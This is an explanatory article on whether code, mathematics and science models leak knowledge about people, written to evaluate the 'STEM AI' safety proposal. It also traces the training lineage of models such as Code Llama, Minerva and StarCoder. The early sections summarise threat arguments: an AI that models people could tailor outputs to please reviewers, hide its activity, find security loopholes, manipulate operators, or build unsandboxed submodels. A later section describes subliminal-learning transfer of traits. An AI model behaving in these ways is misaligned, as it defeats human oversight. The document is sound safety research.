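# Code and science models built on general language models as evidence about leaked knowledge of people

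## Why anyone asks what technical models know about people

Large language models are programs that learn to continue text. Their developers train them on web pages, books, encyclopedias and program code, nearly all of it written by people and much of it about other people. A model therefore learns a great deal about people, such as who holds which office, how a dispute over rent usually goes, and what a nervous customer is likely to say next. Some AI safety researchers regard that knowledge as a hazard in very capable systems and have proposed building systems without it, for instance by training only on mathematics, science and engineering.

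Whether this could work depends partly on how much a model learns about people from technical material alone. Existing models for code, mathematics and science seem to offer a way to test that, but many of them began as general language models, which had already learned about people from general text.

### The case against modelling people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) state the worry most fully in *Thoughts on Human Models*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. They use "human models" to mean anything a system learns that represents human preferences or imitates other parts of human thought and behaviour. One example is a network that predicts, very accurately, whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a network captures what people approve of, which is not quite what they would want on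 reflection, and much of the argument depends on that difference.

Suppose engineers ask an AGI system to design the transit network for a new city. They first test it on invented city data, and it produces sensible-looking designs with metrics and supporting arguments. If the system has no model of people, a design's looking good is decent evidence that it is good, because the system could only have produced it through knowledge of transit. A system that models people may instead have relied on knowledge of what reviewers like. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement that is supposed to check them, so the check is less independent. They compare the system to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose rising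 score reveals less and less about their grasp of the subject.

A weaker version of the problem remains even when the system has no model of people. Engineers who reject odd designs and rebuild the system are selecting for designs that get past them. But that selection happens only between versions of the system, whereas a system with a model of its reviewers can look for designs that will get past them during its own search.

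Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that an implementation error makes a system's behaviour depend on its knowledge in ways nobody planned, so they would prefer that this knowledge not be about people. Their toy example is a flipped sign in the objective, which makes a system pursue the opposite of its intended goal. This is less frightening when the goal is to solve puzzles than when it is to satisfy human preferences. A good psychological model of its operators also makes it easier for a system to hide its activity, find security loopholes and persuade them, and the post places human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space". If a system accurately encodes human values and cares about them, outsiders can also threaten those values to extort something from it.

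Two further concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts human planners might come to contain planner-like parts with aims of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes the second only slightly more likely.

They do not present these arguments as decisive, and they acknowledge difficulties. It is unclear how people would use a system that knows nothing of them to bring about a better future, even if it could prove theorems or manufacture things atom by atom at a superhuman level. Explicit task descriptions tend to leave out things people care about, and it is hard to see how a machine could fill in the gaps without modelling the person who wrote the description. Modelling humans may also be the best way to perform well on many tasks.

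The most important difficulty for technical training data is what Kumar and Garrabrant call implicit human models. Even tasks that seem unrelated to people reveal a little about human motives. A transit system is for passengers, for example, and a puzzle carries traces of its designer. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI raised in a procedurally generated virtual world (one that software builds by rule) would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. A library of mathematics papers falls between the two, since the papers are abstract but written by people.

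### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes and assesses STEM AI, the proposal closest to "train it only on technical material". Developers would train a model purely on abstract science, engineering or mathematics problems, and would use transparency tools, which read what a network is computing, to check that it is not reasoning about anything outside those subjects. The hope is that an AI without complex models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people.

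Restricting the data is only part of the plan. Hubinger expects that the best possible STEM AIs, in the limit, would have goals that conflict with those of humans, so the scheme's safety depends on preventing such goals in practice. Keeping the model's attention inside the sandbox does not quite achieve this, because a model that considers only sandboxed things could still build other models that consider more. He hopes that the absence of human modelling makes the remaining work easier, because he suspects that modelling an agent such as a person makes a system more likely to become an agent itself.

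He is divided on how useful a STEM AI would be. Protein folding or nanotechnology could bring enormous economic gains and cure major illnesses, and if those are the reason to build advanced AI, a STEM AI might be enough. But it would be close to useless for making later AI systems safe, because its own safety comes from never thinking about people, including how to align an AI with them. It could even make matters worse by advancing the technology for building powerful AI without improving our understanding of how to control it.

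Bengio and colleagues (2025) later made a related suggestion in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They observe that most scientific investigations stay within one domain, so a network specialised in that domain may be enough for now. For problems that need broader reasoning, developers could distil a narrow system from a more powerful general one by training it to reproduce the general system's behaviour. The narrow system would then inherit some of the general one's ability to generalise but know only the relevant science. Whether distillation would keep knowledge of people out of the narrow system is a similar open question.

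### The objection from oversight

The main objection is that a system ignorant of people is harder for people to oversee, and that this reduces safety more than the ignorance improves it. In many safety schemes, humans review a system's reasoning as well as its answers, and reward the reasoning they find acceptable. That feedback contains a lot of information about the humans who give it. A developer who wants to keep such information out has to give up much of the feedback and judge by results alone, such as whether a proof checks or a protein folds as predicted. The system must then find its own way of reasoning through something like a blind search, and the reasoning it finds may be alien and very hard to follow.

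The reply is that overseers can more easily detect whether a system is reasoning about people at all than whether that reasoning is manipulative. If a system is meant to think only about physics, any sign of reasoning about people is a warning. Overseers of a system that routinely models people for legitimate reasons would have to tell innocent modelling from manipulation, and the two may look almost identical inside a network.

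This seems right, but it requires transparency tools that can detect the border. It also becomes less convincing as systems become more capable, because a system with its own aims and a use for more resources has a reason to learn about the people who control those resources, and a very capable one could learn quickly. So the proposal looks most plausible for systems only somewhat beyond human ability, on tasks whose results people can verify. Even then, the reply depends on the system starting out ignorant of people.

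### Does technical data leak?

Whether a model trained only on technical material stays ignorant of people is an empirical question. People fill mathematics textbooks with shoppers, trains and unfair dice, and they leave comments in code for their colleagues. A model that reads enough of this might learn a lot about people, or very little. If it learns little, restricting the training data offers real protection. Otherwise, protection depends almost entirely on the transparency tools.

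Developers already select training data to keep other kinds of knowledge out of models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 conference participants discussed, includes training data filters among its priorities for dealing with AI-made sexual abuse material. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is cautiously positive about removing harmful knowledge this way. Emerging evidence suggests that removal works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. The datasets are also so large that developers struggle to be sure they have caught every harmful item. Knowledge about people is more diffuse than either kind of ability. A filter can search for laboratory protocols, but it is hard to say what it should search for to remove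 the evidence that people have beliefs.

"Knowledge about people" is also too vague a phrase to test, because it covers at least four things that bear on the proposal in very different ways.

The most concrete kind of leaked knowledge is facts about named individuals, such as which programmer uses a certain username and what their email address is. Leaking these facts is a privacy problem whatever one thinks of STEM AI, and a system that can name its operators has at least a way to single them out. But such facts give it little leverage over them, because even thousands of email addresses do not reveal what any one owner would fall for.

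Facts about society include, for example, that hospitals have night shifts and companies have legal departments. This knowledge matters for containment because a system planning anything beyond its sandbox would need to know where decisions get made and who holds the resources. It is also hard to remove without making the system bad at practical work. For example, a system can't design transit well without knowing about rush hour.

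A model shows a social stereotype when, for example, it continues a sentence about a nurse with "she" although nothing in the sentence indicates the nurse's sex. Such output harms the people it misjudges, but a crude and often false generalisation about a group would give a model little help in deceiving a particular overseer. Stereotypes are still informative about leakage, because a model can absorb them from patterns of wording that no author meant as a statement about anyone. This is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant meant by implicit human models.

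Another kind of knowledge is the ability to predict what people believe or do. Suppose a woman puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and a colleague moves them to a shelf. To predict that she will look in the drawer when she returns, a model must track what she believes separately from what is true. Most of the safety case depends on whether a model has this ability, since fooling an auditor requires anticipating what the auditor will notice. If technical data taught a model to do this well, the proposal would be seriously weakened, even if the model could not name any living person. A model that had memorized thousands of names but could not predict anyone's behaviour would be a nuisance for privacy, but the argument about manipulation would remain mostly intact. Evidence about one of these kinds of knowledge therefore settles little about the others.

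### How a technical model comes to be

The evidence comes from models with different training histories, which take a few terms to describe. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for any input. Before training, developers set the weights to random values, which is called random initialization, and the network holds no information about people or anything else. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model processes a large body of text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the most common method, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. Some models instead fill in tokens that the program has masked.

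A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during this process. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights. In continued pretraining, developers start from an existing checkpoint and continue the same guessing exercise on a large new body of text. Fine-tuning also starts from a checkpoint, but it usually uses a smaller, more selective set of examples to shape how the model handles a particular task, such as answering questions in a fixed format.

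Minerva, a mathematics model from Google, was built from a general language model called PaLM, for example. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) took three PaLM checkpoints, with roughly 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, and continued training them on mostly technical text. Web pages with mathematical content made up 47.5% of the mixture, papers from the arXiv preprint server another 47.5%, and general natural-language text from PaLM's original training data the last 5%. The two technical sources totalled 38.5 billion tokens. The smallest Minerva processed 164 billion tokens at this stage, enough for about four passes over the technical text, while the largest processed only 26 billion, less than one full pass.

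Lewkowycz and colleagues call this step finetuning. The field uses that term loosely, but "continued pretraining" is more exact, because the training task stayed the same and the new text ran to billions of tokens. The extra training raised the largest model's score on MATH, a set of 12,000 middle-school and high-school problems, from 8.8% as PaLM to 33.6% as Minerva.

Minerva's technical training text contained some information about people too. The team picked web pages for their mathematical notation and kept the ordinary prose around the formulas so that the model would train on both together. Minerva also started from PaLM's weights, so any knowledge it has of people may predate the additional training.

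## Why a general starting checkpoint weakens the evidence

Suppose someone asks Minerva why landlords take a deposit, and it answers correctly. Minerva started from PaLM, which had probably learned about deposits before the technical training began. Minerva would then have answered correctly whether or not landlords turn up often enough in mathematical writing for a model to learn about them.

### The likelihood ratio

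A likelihood ratio expresses how much a finding like this should change anyone's mind. Let L be the hypothesis that restricted data leaks some piece of knowledge about people, and let K be the finding that a model shows that knowledge on a test. The ratio is

P(K | L) / P(K | not L),

which is the probability of K if L is true, divided by the probability of K if L is false. Multiplying the odds that one gave L before the test by this ratio gives the odds that one should give it afterwards. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, while a ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one.

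The table uses invented numbers for an easy piece of knowledge, such as what a deposit is for.

| Invented numbers | Inherited model | Clean model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if restricted data leaks the knowledge | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Chance of passing if it does not | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio after a pass | 1.03 | 16 |
| Likelihood ratio after a failure | 0.40 | 0.21 |

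Someone who thought leakage 50% likely should raise that to 51% if the inherited model passes, and to 94% if the clean model passes. The difference comes almost entirely from the second row. A clean model should rarely pass unless the data leaks, because it has no other source for the knowledge, while an inherited model could have learned it from general text.

The 0.95 would be too high if continued pretraining erased most of what a model knew, but several measurements suggest that it usually doesn't. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) reports that general models trained further on text contradicting facts they had already learned still labelled the superseded facts true more than 97% of the time. LLaMA3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell only from 65.04 to 64.69. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that every model's average over thirteen general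 tests stayed within 0.01 of its parent's. Those runs were meant to update what models know about the world, so their text was probably closer to ordinary web text than code is, and a long run on code could erase more.

### How much of Code Llama's training was code

In *Code Llama*, for example, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) started from the weights of Llama 2, a general language model from Meta that had processed 2 trillion tokens, 80 billion of them code. They then trained it on another 500 billion tokens, of which 85% were code, 8% were natural language related to code (such as questions and answers containing snippets) and 7% were general natural language. They included the general text to help the model keep its language skills.

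Code Llama's training added 425 billion tokens of code to the 80 billion in Llama 2's, for a total of 505 billion out of 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 20%. The largest version, with 70 billion weights, was trained on 1 trillion additional tokens, which raises the share to about 31% if the mixture stayed the same. For code to make up half of the total, the team would have needed to add about 2.6 trillion tokens at that mixture, more than Llama 2's entire pretraining.

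Token counts are only a rough guide to where a model's knowledge came from, because later text may affect the model more than earlier text, and Code Llama went through the code about twice. But if Code Llama knows that hospitals have night shifts, it is much more likely to have learned this from 1.9 trillion tokens of mostly ordinary text than from half a trillion tokens of code. The label "code model" describes its last stage of training and what people use it for, so it can easily mislead someone looking for evidence about leakage.

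OpenAI's Codex also started from general language models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained it from GPT-3 models on 100 billion tokens. They chose GPT-3 as the starting point because they expected its grasp of natural language to help with prompts written in English. They also based Codex's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, on GPT-3's.

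### When an inherited model does not know something

A failure is more informative than a pass. An inherited model could have learned what a deposit is for from general text, and possibly again from technical text. If it still can't answer, it probably didn't learn this well from the technical text. With the invented numbers above, the ratio after a failure is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, which lowers a 50% belief in leakage to 29%. A clean model's failure would lower it to 17%. But an inherited model will rarely fail on anything common enough to matter.

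Forgetting during continued pretraining weakens the evidence further. Suppose the extra training leaves a model unable to produce a fifth of what it would otherwise have shown, regardless of which text taught it. The chance of passing falls from 0.98 to 0.784 if the data leaks, and from 0.95 to 0.76 if it does not. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.216/0.24, or 0.9, and lowers a 50% belief that the data leaks only to 47%.

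How strongly a failed test counts against leakage depends on what the further training removes. If it erased only inherited knowledge, while the code kept reinforcing anything it taught, a failure would be strong evidence against leakage, because the model would have become more like one that started without the inherited knowledge. But a model could also fail because it had lost the ability to answer questions properly, which would hide leaked knowledge as well.

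Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured the losses question by question. They gave the same multiple-choice questions to Qwen2.5, a family of general models, and to the coding and mathematics models that its developers built from it by continued pretraining. They counted the questions that the general model got right and the specialized model got wrong, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. After a similar correction for guessing, the general model with 7 billion weights answered 64.8% of the questions in the Culture group correctly. The coding model lost 10.9 of those percentage points, about a sixth, and the mathematics model lost 17.8, more than a quarter.

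Harmon and colleagues warn that the model may still have the knowledge it seems to have lost, and that the test may have failed to bring it out. In a supplementary test, they found that a coding model asked who was president of the United States might answer and then continue with code, sometimes with the answer embedded in the code. Including examples in the prompt reduced this problem, so the same model can appear to know more or less depending on the prompt.

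A more controlled experiment shows how large the gap can be. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained a model from random weights on statements about 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps.

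The team then retrained the model briefly on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half, where a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. It scored nearly 100% after those 150 steps, and 96% at the end of training on the new people. Almost all of the apparent forgetting concerned how to answer, and the model still held the facts about individuals. A recovery test of this kind is therefore needed before an inherited model's ignorance can be cited as evidence against leakage.

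### Getting evidence from inherited models anyway

A model built on a general checkpoint can still provide some evidence of leakage if it would be unlikely to pass the test without leakage. One way to do this is to compare the model with its starting checkpoint and look only at what the model knows and the checkpoint doesn't. The inherited weights can't easily explain that knowledge.

Code Llama can be roughly compared with Llama 2, the general model it was built on. Rozière and colleagues tested both on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and politics that invite popular misconceptions. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 33.29% for Llama 2 to 26.19% for Code Llama at 7 billion weights, from 41.86% to 33.29% at 13 billion, and from 43.45% to 34.64% at 34 billion. Training on half a trillion tokens of mostly code produced no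 net gain on these questions, though the models could easily have learned some relevant information while losing more.

Averages can hide gains on individual questions, so the models have to be compared question by question. The 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 coding model gained 10.0 points on Culture questions that its parent had missed, even though it did worse on Culture questions overall. This gain may not come from leakage through code. Harmon and colleagues say that gains often reflect better elicitation of existing knowledge, and they describe the added corpora as web-scale and relatively uncurated, so ordinary text could also have supplied some answers.

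Comparing a general model (the parent) with a code or science model built on it (the child) assumes that the added training text was purely technical. Code Llama's was not, since it included 35 billion tokens of general natural language. The comparison also assumes that parent and child handle the test format equally well. Developers could help check this by training a second child from the same parent on an equal amount of machine-generated puzzles. Any gain that appeared in both children could not come from what programmers write about people.

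Even a perfectly run comparison measures something slightly different from what a STEM AI would learn, because the model being tested starts from a general language model. A model that has already learned English can get a lot from a comment like "ask Priya before changing this, she's still annoyed about March", while a model trained only on code may get almost nothing. That difference would make the comparison overstate leakage. But the comparison will understate leakage if the general model has already learned most of what code could teach about people, since further training on code would then add little.

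Another way is to ask about facts that appear only in the technical corpus. Minerva would suit this fairly well, because Lewkowycz and colleagues list both its mathematical web pages and its arXiv papers as absent from PaLM's pretraining. Both models could be asked which colleague is thanked in an obscure paper for finding an error in a lemma. If Minerva gave the name and PaLM could not, Minerva probably learned it from the paper.

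This assumes that the fact appears nowhere in the general text, including on personal homepages and in copies of the paper, and that the model could not guess it, so a famous specialist in the relevant field would be a poor choice. Researchers could avoid the problem by borrowing Zheng and colleagues' method and planting invented people in the technical corpus, such as a fictional maintainer whose habits are mentioned in code comments. They would then have to assume that a model learns from planted comments as it does from real ones.

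Unique facts mostly test knowledge of named individuals. The knowledge that matters most to the safety case is more like knowing where a woman will look for keys that a colleague has moved. Nobody can identify a single document that teaches a model to predict this, so this design can't easily test for it. Evidence about this kind of knowledge has to come from models trained from scratch.

### How general knowledge reaches a model with random weights

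Starting from random weights removes the parent model, but it doesn't guarantee that everything the new model learns comes from restricted data. A general model can still contribute during training by acting as a teacher in distillation, writing training text, supplying or judging the examples for instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests), or choosing which existing documents to include. These routes differ a lot in how much knowledge they could transfer, and the ranking below is a judgement based on what each one passes on.

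Distillation can probably transfer the most knowledge of people. In full distillation, the new model learns to match the general model's probabilities for every possible next token. A human-written sentence that begins "the nurse said that" continues with only one pronoun, but the general model's probabilities show how much more likely "she" is than "he". The new model can therefore pick up the stereotype from one example. If developers distil only on technical problems, much less of this knowledge will get through, but code comments and word problems can still carry it in many places. Bengio and colleagues' suggestion of distilling a narrow scientific system from a general one would depend on limiting how much gets through this way.

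Some evidence suggests that distillation can also pass on traits through unrelated text. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the usual experiment, in which researchers instruct a model to love owls, have it continue number sequences or chess games, and remove any output that refers to owls. They then fine-tune a second copy of the original model on what remains, to see whether it acquires the preference. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), this works mainly when teacher and student share the same starting weights, so a student with its own random weights should be fairly safe. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a case of transfer between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, so the protection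 is incomplete. The owl experiment also tests only a simple preference, which is very different from a working knowledge of people.

Text written by a general model comes next. It reveals only the words the model chose, not its probabilities for the alternatives, but developers can produce billions of tokens of it. The training data for phi-1, a code model, included exercises written by GPT-3.5. A synthetic textbook that explains a sorting algorithm through a queue at a bank can also teach the model trained on it something about banks. Even transcription can add outside knowledge. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, found that modern AI systems for transcribing scanned books inserted modern facts into a corpus that was supposed to end in 1930.

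Instruction tuning usually involves less text and fewer facts than pretraining. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes using a small general model to screen instruction-tuning examples for real people, events and dates. Most examples in every dataset passed, because they consisted largely of formatting instructions, mathematics and code. The amount of text varies, though. Rozière and colleagues used about 5 billion tokens for the instruction-following versions of Code Llama, including dialogues collected for Llama 2 and programming exercises based on questions that Llama 2 generated.

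Instruction tuning does give a model knowledge of what people want from an answer. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge their own model's replies during training, and their model's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After the same kind of training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those in internet articles. This knowledge may matter more than many facts about society when the worry is that systems will produce what reviewers like.

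Selection comes last, since a general model that only picks documents adds no words of its own. Each decision to keep or discard a file carries at most one bit of information, so decisions on 100 million files carry at most 12.5 megabytes, most of which would reflect the quality of the code. Selection can still skew a corpus. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites a method that picks existing examples by how well they agree with a general model under a chosen instruction. A filter that favours well-explained code will also tend to keep files with more prose, which creates more opportunities for the technical data itself to leak knowledge of people.

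### What a clean test requires

Researchers who train models on old text face a similar problem, but they restrict the corpus by date rather than subject. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion weights, trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Levine and colleagues' talkie has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Both teams' precautions, and the places where those precautions failed, suggest what a clean test of technical data would need.

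The model has to start from random weights, and its tokenizer should preferably be built from the restricted corpus. Luo and colleagues built their own tokenizer to keep modern vocabulary out. Reusing a tokenizer is a small risk compared with reusing weights, but its vocabulary still lists names and words that were common in the general text it was built from.

Developers also need a corpus that they can search and that contains no text written by a general model. Filtering alone is not enough. Talkie's training text went through a classifier for anachronisms, yet an earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and describe his legislation, and the larger version knew some details of the Second World War. Because Talkie's training text was meant to end in 1930, these answers show a fault in the corpus. A code model that names a president is harder to interpret. A programmer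 may have used a list of presidents to test a sorting function, which would be real leakage, or a news page may have slipped past the filter. Developers can only tell which happened by searching the training text.

The same standard has to apply to every later stage of training. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) formally counts a text as seen if it appeared in either pretraining or instruction tuning, and allows only unseen text in a valid test. The simplest way to meet this condition is to test the model before any instruction tuning, using a few examples to show it the answer format. If tuning is necessary, a strict alternative is the method of Luo and colleagues, who kept a response only if its words came from a passage in the historical corpus, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". However, they had a modern model, Claude Opus, write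 the first 1,000 questions for those responses, and relied on human reviewers to catch any modern knowledge.

Finally, the model must be able to pass the test if it has the knowledge. It must be large enough to learn from scattered hints, and the questions must be in language it can follow. Luo and colleagues' set of 2,344 historical events includes events from before and after their cutoff. A poor score on the later events is evidence that the model lacks knowledge of them only if it does better on the earlier ones. A test for a code model likewise needs some questions that the model's training text clearly answers.

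A further check is to train a twin, a model with the same architecture and amount of computation but different data. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, and talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's download page, offers it for controlled comparisons. Talkie did worse than its twin on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. For a model restricted to technical data, researchers would train the twin on general text and give it the same test about people. If the twin also failed, the restricted model's failure would be very weak evidence about whether its data leaks.

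## Which code, mathematics and science models began from random weights

Many of the best-known code and mathematics models started from a general checkpoint. Their developers usually say so, though often only in a single clause or table row, and later papers that summarise the models tend to state this vaguely or omit it.

The table gives the starting point of fourteen models. B stands for billion and T for trillion. For the two CodeGen models, the token figures are the sizes of the training corpora.

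| Model | Year | Weights | Starting point | Tokens of training after that | Corpus open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2021 | up to 12B | GPT-3 | 100B | No |
| CodeGen-Multi | 2022 | 350 million to 16.1B | CodeGen-NL (386B tokens, mostly English) | 119B | Yes |
| CodeGen-Mono | 2022 | 350 million to 16.1B | CodeGen-Multi | 72B | No |
| Minerva | 2022 | 8B to 540B | PaLM | 26B to 164B | Described in outline |
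| Code Llama | 2023 | 7B to 70B | Llama 2 (2T tokens) | 500B, or 1T for the largest | No |
| Stable Code 3B | 2024 | 2.8B | Stable LM 3B (about 4T tokens) | 1.3T | Mostly public sources |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 2024 | 16B (Lite version) | DeepSeek-V2 | 6T | No |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2024 | up to 32B | Qwen2.5 (about 18T tokens) | 5.5T | No |
| CodeParrot | 2022 | up to 1.5B | Random weights | 26B | Yes |
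| PolyCoder | 2022 | 160 million to 2.7B | Random weights | 39B | Yes |
| SantaCoder | 2023 | 1.1B | Random weights | about 236B | Yes |
| StarCoderBase | 2023 | 15.5B | Random weights | 1T | Yes |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 2024 | 1B to 33B | Random weights | 2T | No |
| StarCoder2 | 2024 | 3B to 15B | Random weights | 3.3T to 4.3T | Yes |

Some science models also began from random weights, chiefly Galactica, a large model from Meta, and a group of smaller biomedical models. Their developers trained them on scientific writing, which is entirely prose and, in medicine, often about people, so these models test a different kind of restricted data from the code models.

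### Models that began from a general checkpoint

Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022) trained PolyCoder at Carnegie Mellon University. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, their paper on the model, compares PolyCoder's design with those of Codex and CodeParrot, a small model for Python. The comparison lists each model's initial weights and, separately, the source of its knowledge of natural language. Codex got that knowledge from GPT-3, while PolyCoder and CodeParrot started from scratch and got theirs from comments in the code. Anyone studying leakage needs this distinction, which few papers make.

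Stability AI built Stable Code 3B from Stable LM 3B, a general English model that had already processed 100 billion tokens of code and 3.9 trillion tokens of other text (Pinnaparaju, Adithyan and colleagues, 2024, *Stable Code Technical Report*). The company then trained it on about 1.3 trillion more tokens, roughly 80% code and 20% natural language, which included some ordinary web pages. This brought code to about 22% of everything the model had processed, compared with about 20% for most versions of Code Llama.

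The secondary literature is less exact about Qwen2.5-Coder. *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes the coding models as derived from the general Qwen2.5 models and mentions a shared architecture and tokenizer, but not shared weights. Harmon and colleagues' study of forgetting resolves this, since it treats the coding models as continued pretraining of the general ones. The survey *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) gives 5.5 trillion training tokens for the coding models and 18 trillion for what appears to be the general series. If those figures describe successive stages, the coding stage accounted for about 23% of the total tokens.

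Specialised training grew from 500 billion tokens for Code Llama to 5.5 trillion for Qwen2.5-Coder, but its share of total training hardly changed because the general stage grew almost as fast. The larger coding stage therefore does not make a newer model that started from a general model's weights better evidence about leakage.

Smaller projects used the same method. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) describes GPT-CC, whose developers further trained GPT-Neo on Code Clippy, a code dataset. GPT-Neo had been trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text that also contains some code.

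### A chain from English to Python

A model may start from a technical model that was itself built on a general one. CodeGen, a family of models from the software company Salesforce, is an example with three documented steps. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeGen*, started the first model, CodeGen-NL, from random weights and trained it on the Pile. They counted 354.7 billion tokens of natural language and 31.6 billion of code in the processed corpus.

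They then used those weights to start CodeGen-Multi, which they trained on a corpus of about 119 billion tokens of code in six programming languages. They started CodeGen-Mono from CodeGen-Multi's weights and trained it on another 71.7 billion tokens of Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, the largest model's success rate in one attempt rose from 14.2% before these two stages to 18.3% after the first and 29.3% after the second.

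Natural language makes up 61% of the tokens in the three corpora combined. This isn't apparent from the last step alone, in which a Python model is built from a code model.

CodeGen still allows a cleaner comparison of parent and child than Code Llama does, because the step from CodeGen-NL to CodeGen-Multi added only files the team selected by programming-language extension. Both models are available in four sizes. Knowledge that appears in CodeGen-Multi but not in CodeGen-NL would be decent evidence of leakage from code, subject to the usual limits of such comparisons.

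Models that share a name can differ in how they were trained. Rozière and colleagues built the instruction-following versions of Code Llama with 7, 13 and 34 billion weights on the Code Llama models of the same size. They built the 70-billion-weight version on Code Llama - Python, which had gone through a further 100 billion tokens of Python-heavy training. A researcher who compares the 70-billion-weight version with the smaller ones is therefore also comparing different training histories.

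A chain of models can also start with technical material. StarCoder's developers first trained StarCoderBase from scratch on such material, then trained it on another 35 billion tokens of Python to produce StarCoder. A model labelled "fine-tuned" therefore need not descend from one trained on general text. Determining whether it does requires tracing the chain back to the model that began with random weights and checking the training data at every step from there.

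### Models that began from random weights

PolyCoder is probably the cleanest case of a code model that began from random weights. Xu and colleagues used the architecture of GPT-2, an early general language model from OpenAI, but not its weights. They collected popular repositories (shared project folders) in twelve programming languages from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. From each repository they kept only the files in its main programming language, which would normally leave out discussion threads and separate documentation. They also trained the tokenizer on a random 5% of their own data. Anything PolyCoder learned about people must therefore have come mostly from comments, the names programmers gave to parts of their code, and text embedded in the programs.

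It is also a weak model. The largest version trained on eight graphics processors for about six weeks and processed 39 billion tokens. Its error on held-out code was still falling when training stopped, a strong sign to Xu and colleagues that it could have learned more from the same data. CodeParrot processed even fewer tokens, 26 billion, all of them Python.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained every model in its original DeepSeek-Coder series from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), the paper on the series' successor.

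The evidence that SantaCoder, StarCoderBase and StarCoder2 began from random weights is less direct. All three come from BigCode, an open research collaboration that the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow run. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, describe a base run of 118 billion tokens and a final model that used twice the computation, which implies about 236 billion tokens. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, account for all of StarCoderBase's trillion training tokens as 250,000 steps of 4 million tokens each. They say so when one of their models started from another, as StarCoder did. Rozière and colleagues also contrast StarCoder with Codex on whether the model began from random weights.

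The tokenizers are also evidence of a random start. A language model's first layer holds one list of numbers for each entry in its vocabulary, so a parent model's first layer would need some rebuilding to fit a new vocabulary. Both BigCode teams built new vocabularies of 49,152 entries, with SantaCoder's built from 600,000 files of Python, Java and JavaScript. Together these details make a random start very likely, although an explicit statement that the models were trained from scratch would be stronger evidence.

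A borrowed tokenizer is weak evidence that a model began from another model's weights, because teams often reuse a vocabulary for convenience. CodeGen-NL, for example, used an extended version of GPT-2's vocabulary but started from random weights.

### Clean weights with general text

Some models trained from scratch still had general text in their corpora. According to *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), 3% of that model's corpus was Chinese articles unrelated to code, which the team included to improve its Chinese. If that share holds for the 2 trillion training tokens, the model trained on about 60 billion tokens of general prose, more than the total number of tokens used to train PolyCoder. Although DeepSeek-Coder began from random weights, it therefore can't show what a model learns from code alone.

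StarCoder2 has to be judged separately at each size because the training data differed. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) included about 6 billion tokens of English Wikipedia in the training data for the versions with 7 and 15 billion weights. They left Wikipedia, scientific papers and mathematical web pages out of the data for the version with 3 billion weights, reasoning that a small model has less capacity for varied material. The smallest version is therefore the best of the three for studying leakage. A researcher who chose the largest because it was the most capable could easily mistake knowledge from Wikipedia for something programmers had unintentionally revealed.

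General models helped to make some corpora too, most clearly that of phi-1, with its exercises by GPT-3.5.

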